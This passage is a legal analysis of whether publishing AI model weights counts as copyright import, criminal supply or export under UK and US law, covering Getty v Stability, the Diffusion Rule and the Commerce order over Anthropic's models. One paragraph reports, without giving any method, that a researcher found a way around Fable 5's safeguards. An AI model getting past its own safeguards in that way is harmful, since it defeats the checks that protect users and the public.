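The fullest British discussion of published weights is in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, a High Court copyright judgment of 4 November 2025. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the British company Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators. Stability admitted that at least some training images came from Getty's websites, but Getty had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, so it abandoned its claim about training. It also dropped its copyright claim over the images the model produced, after Stability blocked the relevant prompts.

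The remaining claim concerned the weights. Section 22 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 makes it an infringement to import an "article" into the UK, other than for private and domestic use, if the importer knows or has reason to believe that it is an infringing copy. Section 23 covers other dealings, including distributing such an article in the course of a business. An article made abroad can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

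Getty argued that the weights met this description. It said that people imported Stable Diffusion into the UK by downloading it, and that Stability distributed it through Hugging Face.

Stability replied that an article must be a physical object because nobody can import or possess abstract information. It cited a case about shoes in which the judge had dated importation from the goods' physical arrival. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed. The 1988 Act doesn't define "article", so she took its meaning from the surrounding provisions, which treat storing a work electronically in any medium as copying it. Parliament knew only physical media such as floppy disks in 1988, but she considered cloud storage a development of the same kind. If the law covered only tangible articles, copyright owners would lose this protection whenever someone dealt in copies electronically.

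This part of the ruling matters for anyone who publishes weights, whatever the training data, but it is open to challenge. According to Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, it appears to depart from EU copyright principles, which raises questions about whether it fits with the EU law the UK has retained.

### Why Getty still lost

The court agreed with Getty that model weights can be an "article", but not that these weights were an "infringing copy". Getty argued that they were an infringing copy because making them had involved copying its photographs. It did not allege that the weights contained any of the photographs.

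The judge held that an article cannot be an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy. She relied on *Sony v Ball* (2004), which concerned memory chips that held copied game data for a fraction of a second and were infringing copies only while they held it. Stable Diffusion's weights had changed in response to the photographs but had never stored them. An expert witness said that one training dataset was about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the first versions were 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 1/64,000 of that size.

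Getty objected that developers could escape British copyright law by training models abroad and bringing them into the UK. That is a fair description of the outcome, since companies can choose where to rent computers. The judge answered that Parliament had legislated against dealing in copies, so a model that is not a copy falls outside the law's purpose.

She also made findings that her decision didn't depend on, in case a higher court disagrees with her. They are the closest thing to a British ruling on how the law treats an upload.

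| How people obtained the model | Finding if the weights were an infringing copy |
|---|---|
| Versions 2.0, 2.1 and XL, from Stability's pages on Hugging Face | UK downloads are imports, and Stability distributed the model |
| Versions 1.1 to 1.4, from a university group's pages on GitHub and Hugging Face | Stability is not directly liable |
| DreamStudio and other hosted access, on servers outside the UK | No import or distribution, because users receive no copy |

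For versions 2.0 and XL, the judge found that there had been many downloads in the UK, perhaps millions. It made no difference whether Stability or the user did the importing, because an article can become an infringing copy through an import by anyone. (The judgment also names version 1.6 among the distributed models, which looks like a slip, since it records earlier that nobody had published those weights.)

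Under this part of British copyright law, a developer faces less legal risk if it keeps the weights on a foreign server. The Commission does not make this distinction between hosted access and uploads under the AI Act.

### Who released the first versions?

The dispute over versions 1.1 to 1.4 of Stable Diffusion is relevant to anyone who funds an open model. CompVis, a research group at a Munich university, published them on its own pages in August 2022. Stability provided the computing power, helped develop them, and announced the release on its website with links to the files. Its chief executive had called Stable Diffusion "our" model in emails to potential backers.

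The judge still found that Stability had not released these versions on the CompVis pages. In her view, the links only directed people to the files, and "our" was how collaborators talk. She gave weight to who controlled the pages, and noted that the licence named two researchers and unnamed contributors as the copyright owners. When version 2.0 came out, the files were on Stability's own pages and the licence named Stability.

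This gives funders only limited reassurance. Getty had expressly chosen not to argue that Stability was jointly liable with the researchers, so the judge considered only direct liability. Under English law, even commissioning or procuring an infringement doesn't create direct liability. A claimant who pleaded joint liability on similar facts might do better.

Getty also brought a trade mark claim because some generated images carried imitations of its watermark, and it won a small part of that claim. The judge used the release date of each model version as the date when use of the marks began, which she called the only sensible approach in very unusual circumstances. Her approach resembles the Commission's single date for each model, but it is not a ruling on product law.

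### The appeal

In a later High Court ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She accepted that the appeal had a real prospect of success and that no court had considered the question before. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) previewed the Court of Appeal hearing, which fell in the week of 9 November 2026. The High Court's earlier ruling stands unless the Court of Appeal overturns it.

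Both halves of the ruling may be reconsidered. Taylor Wessing (2026) expected Stability to ask the court to reconsider whether an article can be intangible. If Stability succeeded, sections 22 and 23 would no longer cover downloads, even of a model that contained copied photographs.

If Getty succeeded instead, third parties could also be liable, according to Taylor Wessing. Section 23 also covers possessing an infringing copy in the course of a business, so a British company with downloaded weights on its servers could infringe once it had reason to believe that training them in the UK would have been unlawful.

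### What the Munich court decided

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided on 11 November 2025, a week after the Getty judgment, the German music rights society GEMA sued over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had produced largely word for word in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics. It held that lyrics fixed in a model's weights are reproductions under copyright law, even though nobody can locate where a line is stored, and that the EU exception for text and data mining did not cover these reproductions. The judgment was open to appeal.

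OpenAI ran those models on its own servers, so the case did not concern a public release of weights. A later decision of the same court about a music generator, *GEMA v Suno*, is closer to that situation. According to a law firm's summary quoted in The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court treated offering the model as a separate infringement, communication to the public. The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work in a compressed and imperfect form.

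The Suno and *Getty* courts had different evidence, so The Freelance overstates the conflict when it writes that the Suno decision directly contradicts *Getty*. The Munich judges in Suno had evidence that the model reproduced songs. In London, the experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce near-identical versions of some training images, but Getty did not claim that it had done so with any of the photographs in the lawsuit.

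A claimant with such evidence could use the *Getty* judgment against a developer. The judge required the weights to have contained a copy, and a language model's weights would meet that requirement if they contained a memorised novel. On her other findings, each British download would be an import and the developer's upload a distribution, which would leave only the developer's knowledge in dispute. A developer therefore has good reason to test for memorised text before publishing weights in the UK.

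### Models made for child abuse images

Criminal law can cover the supply of intangible files. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 amends the Sexual Offences Act 2003 to criminalise making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator". The term covers anything, including a program or information in electronic form, that someone has made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images or to help create them. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

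Weights are information in electronic form, so it doesn't matter whether they count as software or goods. The offence doesn't depend on payment or commercial activity either. A hobbyist who posts such a model for free arguably offers to supply it as soon as the page is public, and supplies it when someone downloads it.

The words "made or adapted" limit the offence. A developer who publishes a general image generator does not commit it, even if a criminal could misuse the model, because the model was not made to produce abuse images. Someone who fine-tunes the model on abuse images does commit the offence, as does someone who publishes only a small add-on file with the same effect. A model whose maker has removed its safeguards to allow legal pornography is harder to judge. A prosecutor would probably look at the training images, the file names and how the maker advertised it.

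The offence's rules for internet hosts follow those in a 2015 law against paedophile manuals. A host that stores a user's file is protected if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it knows. A hub that ignores a specific report would lose that protection, and it may also have duties under the Online Safety Act.

Developers also worried that testing a model for this ability might itself be a crime. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let ministers authorise AI companies and child-protection bodies to run such tests.

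Many parts of the Act take effect on dates that ministers set by regulation rather than at Royal Assent, so whether the offence applies to a particular upload depends on the date they set for the offence. Older offences cover the images themselves, and a person who supplies a model believing that someone will use it to make such images may already be guilty of assisting a crime.

### Is an upload an export?

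Under the Export Control Order 2008, a "transfer" of software or technology can be electronic, so no goods have to cross a border. Great Britain also kept the EU's older rules for items with both civil and military uses. Those rules count making such software or technology available electronically to people abroad as an export. Uploading weights to a public hub fits that description well.

A licence is normally necessary only if the item is on the UK's control lists, which have no specific entry for the weights of general-purpose models. A specialised model could still fall under an entry because of what it does. For example, one entry covers software specially designed to command or deliver intrusion tools, which break into computers without the owner's knowledge.

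The lists describe software as programs, meaning sequences of instructions, so weights don't fit that definition well either. Weights may fit better under "technology", which means specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item and can take the form of models, formulae or tables. The weights of a model trained to design missile guidance could meet that test, but those of a general-purpose chatbot that can answer some aerospace engineering questions probably would not.

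Even controlled software and technology is generally exempt if it is "in the public domain", a rule that comes from an international agreement between exporting states. The material must be available without restrictions on further dissemination, other than those that arise only from copyright. Weights published under the Apache licence should qualify, but weights under a research licence that forbids people to pass the files on are much less likely to. Llama 3.1 falls between the two, because Meta allows redistribution but sets conditions on use.

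The public-domain exemption may not cover the first upload. The weights are still private until then, so an official could argue that the upload exports controlled material, which enters the public domain only afterwards. The developer's best reply is section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002. It bars ministers from using control orders to regulate making information generally available to the public, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than it must. This protection is strong but not absolute, so a developer whose model is close to a listed military use would be wise to ask for a ruling before uploading.

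An exporter also needs a licence for an unlisted item if it knows that the item is meant for weapons of mass destruction, or if the government tells it that the item may be. Someone who uploads weights for anyone to download seldom knows of a user with that purpose. Sending the same files privately to a foreign weapons laboratory would be more likely to require a licence.

In Northern Ireland, the EU's current dual-use regulation applies instead of the older rules. It also treats making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU as an export, and it has the same public domain exemption.

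## Is posting weights online an export under US law?

A developer in the United States who posts a general-purpose model's weights for anyone to download and share does not normally need an export licence. As of December 2026, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not apply to published technology and software, and posting on a public website counts as publishing. Sending private weights abroad is an export, although sending them to most destinations does not currently require a licence. In June 2026, the Commerce Department also treated access to a hosted model as an export, which raised the question of whether the department could stop a developer from uploading weights.

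### What the regulations cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under section 734.3, the regulations apply to items in the United States, items of American origin anywhere in the world, and some foreign items made with American technology or parts. An item can be a physical commodity, software or technology. A French company's weights can therefore come under the EAR just because the company keeps them in a private repository on a server in Virginia.

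An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains this "deemed export" rule using the text of section 734.13(b). If a company shows controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer in Seattle, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, unless the engineer is a permanent resident of the United States.

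Deemed exports do not include object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, so it matters whether weights are technology or something closer to object code. The Bureau has described AI models as software programs, but its 2025 control for weights put them in the technology group of its list. According to *Harvard Law Review*, access to weights is probably a release of technology.

An item subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a licence. The Commerce Control List gives each sensitive item a classification number and a set of destinations for which exporters need a licence. Exporters can send most unlisted items abroad without one, unless the items are going to an embargoed country or a blocked organisation, or are intended for certain dangerous uses. General-purpose weights currently have no entry on the list. A model trained for a specific military task could fall under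 another entry, or under the State Department's separate rules for arms.

### When are weights "published"?

Section 734.7 excludes published material from the regulations. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* covers unclassified technology and software made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Its examples include open libraries, conferences, and posting on publicly accessible websites.

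Price doesn't affect whether information counts as published, since the rule's examples include subscriptions that anyone can buy. Under an earlier version, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 734.7 Published information and software*, the test was whether the interested public could generally get the information, and publications had to be free or cost no more than copying and distribution. A developer now has to look more closely at what its licence says about sharing.

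The MIT licence, like the Apache licence, lets anyone redistribute the work if they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. A court would be unlikely to treat that condition as a restriction on dissemination, because it doesn't limit who can receive the weights.

Licences that limit use are harder to classify because many also limit sharing. Section 734.7 refers to restrictions on dissemination, not on use, so a ban on using the model for surveillance should not matter if everyone may still pass on the files. A research licence that forbids people to share the weights fails the test, even if anyone can download them. A non-commercial licence that allows sharing free of charge but not sale is a closer case, because selling copies is also a way to disseminate them.

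Llama 3.1 probably counts as "published", though this is arguable because most people may redistribute it but companies above Meta's 700-million-user threshold need permission first. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reads the section too broadly in stating that every open-weight model, including Llama, qualifies automatically, but its reading is close to how the Bureau has used the term. In 2025, when Llama 3.1 was the best-known American open-weight model, the Bureau used "open-weight" and "published" almost interchangeably and did not mention licence terms.

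A sign-up form does not by itself stop weights from counting as published. If anyone who enters a name and email address gets the weights and may share them, the form works much like the subscriptions in the section's examples. The weights do not count as published if the developer reviews each application and accepts only academics, because only a selected group can then get them, or if users have to promise to keep the files to themselves.

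An export warning that only tells users to obey trade law adds little, since that law does not restrict published files. But if the developer, as a precaution, forbids users to pass the weights to anyone in a list of countries, it restricts their further dissemination and may weaken the exclusion it was relying on.

### Before publication, and after a leak

Until the upload, the weights are unpublished and therefore subject to the EAR. If the developer sends them to a contractor in India for testing, it exports them. Section 734.7 makes some allowance for academics who submit a manuscript, a dataset, algorithms or another "representation of knowledge" to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, if they intend the material to become public once it is accepted. Weights that accompany a paper could qualify, but weights that a company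 sends to a foreign customer for an early trial would not.

The section does not say who must make the material public, so it is unclear whether leaked weights count as published. In early 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, under a licence for non-commercial research. Within about a week, someone had posted the files for anyone to download. Meta's release was not publication, because the company chose the recipients. The leak made the weights available to the public, but Meta had not given permission and sent takedown requests, so anyone who shared the files further faced a legal restriction.

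Leaked weights probably do not count as published while their owner still objects. Otherwise a thief could remove a controlled item from the regulations by posting it. A practical argument for the opposite view is that prosecuting someone for exporting a file that anyone abroad can already download would achieve little.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States once had an export control written specifically for general-purpose weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, mainly concerned advanced chips, but it also created control list entry 4E091 for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count included later training such as fine-tuning, but not data collection and preparation.

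The rule required a licence to send such weights to any country. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories were exempt if they took specified security measures. The Bureau would normally refuse a licence for most other destinations. The rule also covered weights trained outside the United States if the developer had used advanced chips made with American technology, a condition that most large training projects worldwide met.

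The Bureau said it controlled the weights themselves mainly because someone who has them can more easily remove a model's safeguards, and because a single theft or diversion can spread copies widely. The Bureau did not control API access, so a company could keep the weights in the United States and sell the model's answers to customers abroad.

The entry did not cover published weights, whatever their training compute. The Bureau said it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". Open weights could let small research groups study safety and defences against cyberattacks, small firms build products such as translation tools, and governments examine the models for themselves. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on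 Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives a more practical reason: nobody can contain weights once they are public.

A second exclusion covered closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. The Bureau reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model weaker than one they could download for free. So whenever someone published a stronger model, the rule would cover fewer closed ones. This is another reason not to count leaks as publication, since one leaked model could otherwise free many companies from the licence requirement.

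People who privately fine-tuned published weights had an allowance. They could add up to 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. Suppose that model took 9 × 10^25 operations:

- 25% of the original: 2.25 × 10^25, which is the higher figure and so the allowance.
- A company adds 2 × 10^25: the total is 1.1 × 10^26, but the new weights stay outside the rule.
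- A company adds 3 × 10^25: the total is 1.2 × 10^26, and the company needs a licence to export the new weights.

The company in the last example could have avoided the licence by publishing the weights. It is odd that a company would have needed permission to give its weights to one Brazilian hospital but not to give them to everyone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes from such exemptions that the rule was largely symbolic. But the rule would still have mattered, because a company that has spent heavily on its best model usually wants to sell access to it, and the rule would have controlled where the company could store the weights.

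### What became of the rule

The rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, although the government never enforced it. Some sources say it ended earlier. Rozenshtein, a law professor, writes that President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, and *Harvard Law Review* gives May 2025.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that Commerce "announced" a rescission in the web version of its press release but "initiated" one in the PDF version. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the rescission process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. In May 2026 GAO accepted that the rule was still legally in effect. It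 also decided that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

The Bureau of Industry and Security sent a final rule on the subject to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). It formally rescinded the older rule on 19 November 2026 through a new one, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removes entry 4E091 but keeps a few of the older rule's provisions on chips.

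The table shows the difference for a company in Seattle whose closed model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and is stronger than any published model. The customers in this example are ordinary businesses based in the countries named.

| What the company does | Under the Diffusion Rule, on paper from 15 May 2025 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights under the MIT licence | No licence | No licence |
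| Sends the weights to a customer in Brazil | Licence, normally refused | No licence |
| Sends the weights to a customer in France | No licence if the security conditions are met | No licence |
| Sells API access in Brazil | No licence | No licence, unless Commerce orders otherwise |

A company that sent such weights to Brazil in early 2026 without a licence technically broke a rule in force at the time. A later administration could in theory pursue the company, but the government's public promise not to enforce the rule would give it a good argument in its defence.

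### The order over Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The exception in the table's last row comes from an order to Anthropic, an American AI company, over its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic runs both on its own servers and does not publish their weights. The order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent on 12 June 2026. Such a letter tells one exporter that it needs a licence for a particular transaction, and it takes effect immediately, without a public rulemaking.

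*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that Anthropic needed a licence to export or re-export either model, or to transfer it within a foreign country. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

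The government acted after a researcher at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to the account summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the method enabled a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that it had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

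The letter relied on two legal grounds:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act**, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the EAR**, which lets the Bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.

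Neither ground fits well. *Harvard Law Review* points out that the second ground concerns a defined set of countries, while the letter covered foreigners from everywhere and did not name any military-intelligence use. The first ground depends on an interagency process for identifying emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported that the Bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Commerce could reply that it had listed AI as a candidate technology as early as 2018, but listing a general category is not the same as making a finding about two named models.

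The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models by letter (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick based the withdrawal on a new evaluation of the risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not concede that the department had lacked the power to impose the controls.

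Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington, asking a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). It claims that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Because the order was withdrawn a week later, the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide, so the case may never produce a ruling on what counts as an export.

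### Why access to a hosted model was a new kind of export

People who use a model through an API never receive its weights. The Bureau had consistently treated such remote use of software as outside the regulations, as long as the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies have relied on these opinions, which were still on the Bureau's website in June 2026.

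The definition of "release" supports the same conclusion. *Harvard Law Review* quotes the Bureau's 2016 explanation that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The House of Representatives also seemed to think that existing powers did not cover remote access, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely.

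Commerce could reply that access lets foreign companies copy a model's abilities by distillation. But *Harvard Law Review* compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, which a skilled person can sometimes do. The regulations still leave object code out of deemed exports, so the possibility of laborious copying does not seem to be enough to make access a deemed export.

Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's answer might itself be technology under the EAR, which define the term broadly as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that explained how to build a controlled cyber weapon might qualify. Just Security likewise distinguishes control of outputs from control of weights. Rozenshtein's argument is more convincing for particular answers than for a whole model. The order covered everything Fable 5 produced, and most of that had nothing to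 do with any controlled item.

*Harvard Law Review* also suggests that Anthropic could have used the "published" exclusion, since so many people had access to the models. That seems doubtful, because the public could get the models' answers but not the weights or the code.

This argument does not apply to downloadable weights, because a user in Toronto who downloads the files receives the model itself. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export control. An upload therefore looks much more like an export than API access does, and its protection from export controls comes almost entirely from the exclusion for published material.

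### Could Commerce stop an upload in advance?

Suppose the Seattle company announces that it will publish its best weights next Monday, and on Friday it receives a letter like Anthropic's. The government could argue, as an official could under British export law, that the exclusion does not cover the first upload, because nobody has made the weights available yet. It could also argue that the risk of diversion is obvious, because anyone could download the published weights, including military-intelligence services in China and Russia.

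The company answers that this reading would defeat the exclusion, because all information is unpublished until someone publishes it. If the Bureau could require permission for the first posting, the section would protect people who repeat information but not the person who first publishes it, even though the section lists posting on the internet as a way to publish.

The section's rule on gun files supports the company's position. Since 2020, paragraph (c) has kept certain files for making firearms subject to the EAR even when someone posts them online, if the files are ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. That paragraph would have served little purpose if Commerce could already stop people from posting any software that was not yet public. Some published encryption software also remains subject to the EAR under a special rule.

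But the same paragraph suggests a safer approach than relying on a letter. Commerce could amend section 734.7 so that the weights of certain models remain subject to the EAR after posting. Weights resemble the gun files in that both are ready for a machine to use. Mayer Brown mentions another tool, a temporary control-list category known as 0Y521, which the Bureau could use once it had defined the technical features that concern it. A new entry alone would not cover open weights, because published material would still be outside the regulations.

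Export rules are largely exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public first, so such an amendment could come quickly. The Bureau seems to have believed in 2025 that it had this power, because it wrote that it was not "today" imposing controls on open-weight models and that the government would keep watching the risks.

On the current text, the company has the better argument against a letter, but it might still not publish on Monday. Wilful export violations carry up to 20 years in prison, and a developer cannot undo an upload if a court later disagrees. Even a legally weak order could therefore delay a release for months while lawyers argued about it.

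The First Amendment may also limit export controls on weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections.

### The protection for informational materials

US sanctions law separately protects publishing. Sanctions often rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners in a national emergency. The Berman Amendment (50 U.S.C. § 1702(b)(3)) bars the President from using that Act to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials". The protection applies to any format, and its examples include publications, films and CD-ROMs. Exceptions include some exports controlled to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism.

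Nobody has settled whether weights qualify. A developer could argue that a file of weights is recorded information and that the list of examples is open-ended. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington relied partly on this protection to block restrictions on the video app TikTok, because the restrictions would have indirectly regulated what its users share. The government could answer that people use weights to run a machine rather than reading them.

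The Treasury, which administers most sanctions, interprets the protection narrowly for software, and its Iran rules exclude software that is subject to the EAR. Published weights are outside the EAR, so this exclusion does not cover them, but it would cover the same file if it were instead transferred privately to a university in Tehran.

The EAR generally lack the Berman Amendment's limit, as *Harvard Law Review* says, but the statute that Lutnick's letter cited includes it. Section 4817(b)(4) bars Commerce from using its emerging-technology power to control technology described in section 1702(b), the provision that contains the Berman Amendment. If weights are informational materials, the first ground in the letter would not support an order against publishing them. Legion's complaint argued that the order over Fable 5 violated the Berman Amendment. That argument would be stronger for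 a developer who wants to publish a file than for a company that sells a service.

### Where controls can still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The law as of late 2026 suggests two possible ones. Private transfers of weights are already exports, so Commerce could restore an entry like 4E091 without changing the "published" exclusion. It can also restrict the chips that developers need for training.

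The November 2026 rule takes the second approach. It requires a licence to export advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not have to decide whether renting computing power is itself an export, because it attached the condition to the chips. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule entirely as a measure on chips and servers.

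People who want controls on publication itself can argue that it can't be undone. Commerce could reverse its order over Fable 5 in 18 days, and Anthropic could also have switched the model off again. Neither is possible once weights have been uploaded, so a government that wants to prevent misuse has to act before publication.

Opponents reply that American controls would mostly remove American models. An essay that Lawfare published in July 2026 calls the chip controls a cautionary tale, because the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed while they were in force. It reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of AI users, so the figure probably overstates the Chinese share of the wider market.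 It still shows that developers who lost access to American weights would have alternatives. The Bureau used similar reasoning in 2025, when it declined to control models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations partly because foreign developers already offered them.

The balance depends on how far the best American weights are ahead of what anyone can already download. A licence requirement achieves little for a model that only matches a free Chinese one. It could delay the spread of a model with dangerous abilities that no published model has. The Diffusion Rule drew this distinction for closed models.

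As of early December 2026, Commerce had no published rule requiring a licence to post general-purpose weights, and it had turned some of its attention to foreign developers. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration would almost certainly add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. A listing would make it harder for a Chinese developer to buy American chips. It would not stop Americans from downloading that developer's weights, because a download into the United States is not an export from it. It also would not stop the developer from downloading weights that an American company had published.

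Informal pressure may matter more than the regulations. In June 2026 the President signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government before the companies release advanced models. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system. Conner wrote in October that the administration had not published its framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. A developer planning to publish the weights of a very capable model can therefore conclude from section 734.7 that it needs no licence, yet still not know whether the government expects to see the model first.

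## What did the encryption disputes settle about publishing code?

The encryption disputes of the 1990s changed American export rules more than they changed constitutional law. Since January 2000, people in the United States have been able to post encryption source code on a public website without a licence, originally on condition that they told the government where to find it. One federal appeals court has held that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers source code. Another struck down the licensing of encryption source code but later withdrew its opinion. Neither court decided how the First Amendment applies to compiled code, which a computer can run directly. Model weights resemble compiled code more closely than source code.

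### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996, the State Department controlled most encryption software under the US Munitions List, which also covers tanks and radar systems. Officials feared that strong encryption would stop American intelligence agencies from reading foreign communications.

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email. Others posted it on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether posting a free program where foreigners can download it is an export.

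MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. The US government did not stop printed books from leaving the country, and a reader abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

### The book and the disk

Philip Karn, an engineer, challenged this difference between paper and disk. In 1994 he asked the State Department whether it controlled *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes source code for several strong ciphers. The department said it did not. Karn then asked about a floppy disk with the same source code, and the department classified the disk as a munition.

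Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia assumed that the source code was speech but upheld the control. He reasoned that the government restricted the disk because it made encryption easier, not because officials disliked the ideas on it. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, a test from a 1968 case about burning draft cards. A restriction passes if it serves an important government interest unrelated to suppressing expression and limits speech no more than that interest requires.

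Karn objected that foreigners could already get the same code from the internet. Richey refused to weigh that objection because he thought judges should not second-guess the President's foreign policy. He also found it rational to treat the disk differently from the book, since Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort.

The decision has little authority today. In late 1996 the President moved control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The D.C. Circuit then sent the case back in *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), an unpublished order that lawyers may not cite as precedent. When the government relaxed the rules in 2000, Karn let the case end as moot. He wrote on his website, *The Applied Cryptography Case*, that for practical purposes he had got everything he wanted.

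### Bernstein's withdrawn victory

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had described in a paper and two programs written in C. The department said he needed a licence for all three. After he sued in 1995, it dropped the requirement for the paper but not for the programs.

Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to make a political argument. The rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn a piece of data into a short code that is hard to reverse. He wanted to show that this distinction made no sense because anyone could build encryption out of a hash function. His source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

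In May 1999, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer. The majority answered that programmers also write source code for people to read, and that a text does not lose its protection because it has a function.

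The judges then found the licensing system unconstitutional for reasons that had little to do with computers. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline. Applicants who were refused a licence could not challenge the decision in court.

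The majority called its ruling narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it explicitly left the question of object code undecided, because Snuffle involved none and neither side had offered evidence about it. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought most people who export encryption code want to give others a working tool and few want to discuss how it works.

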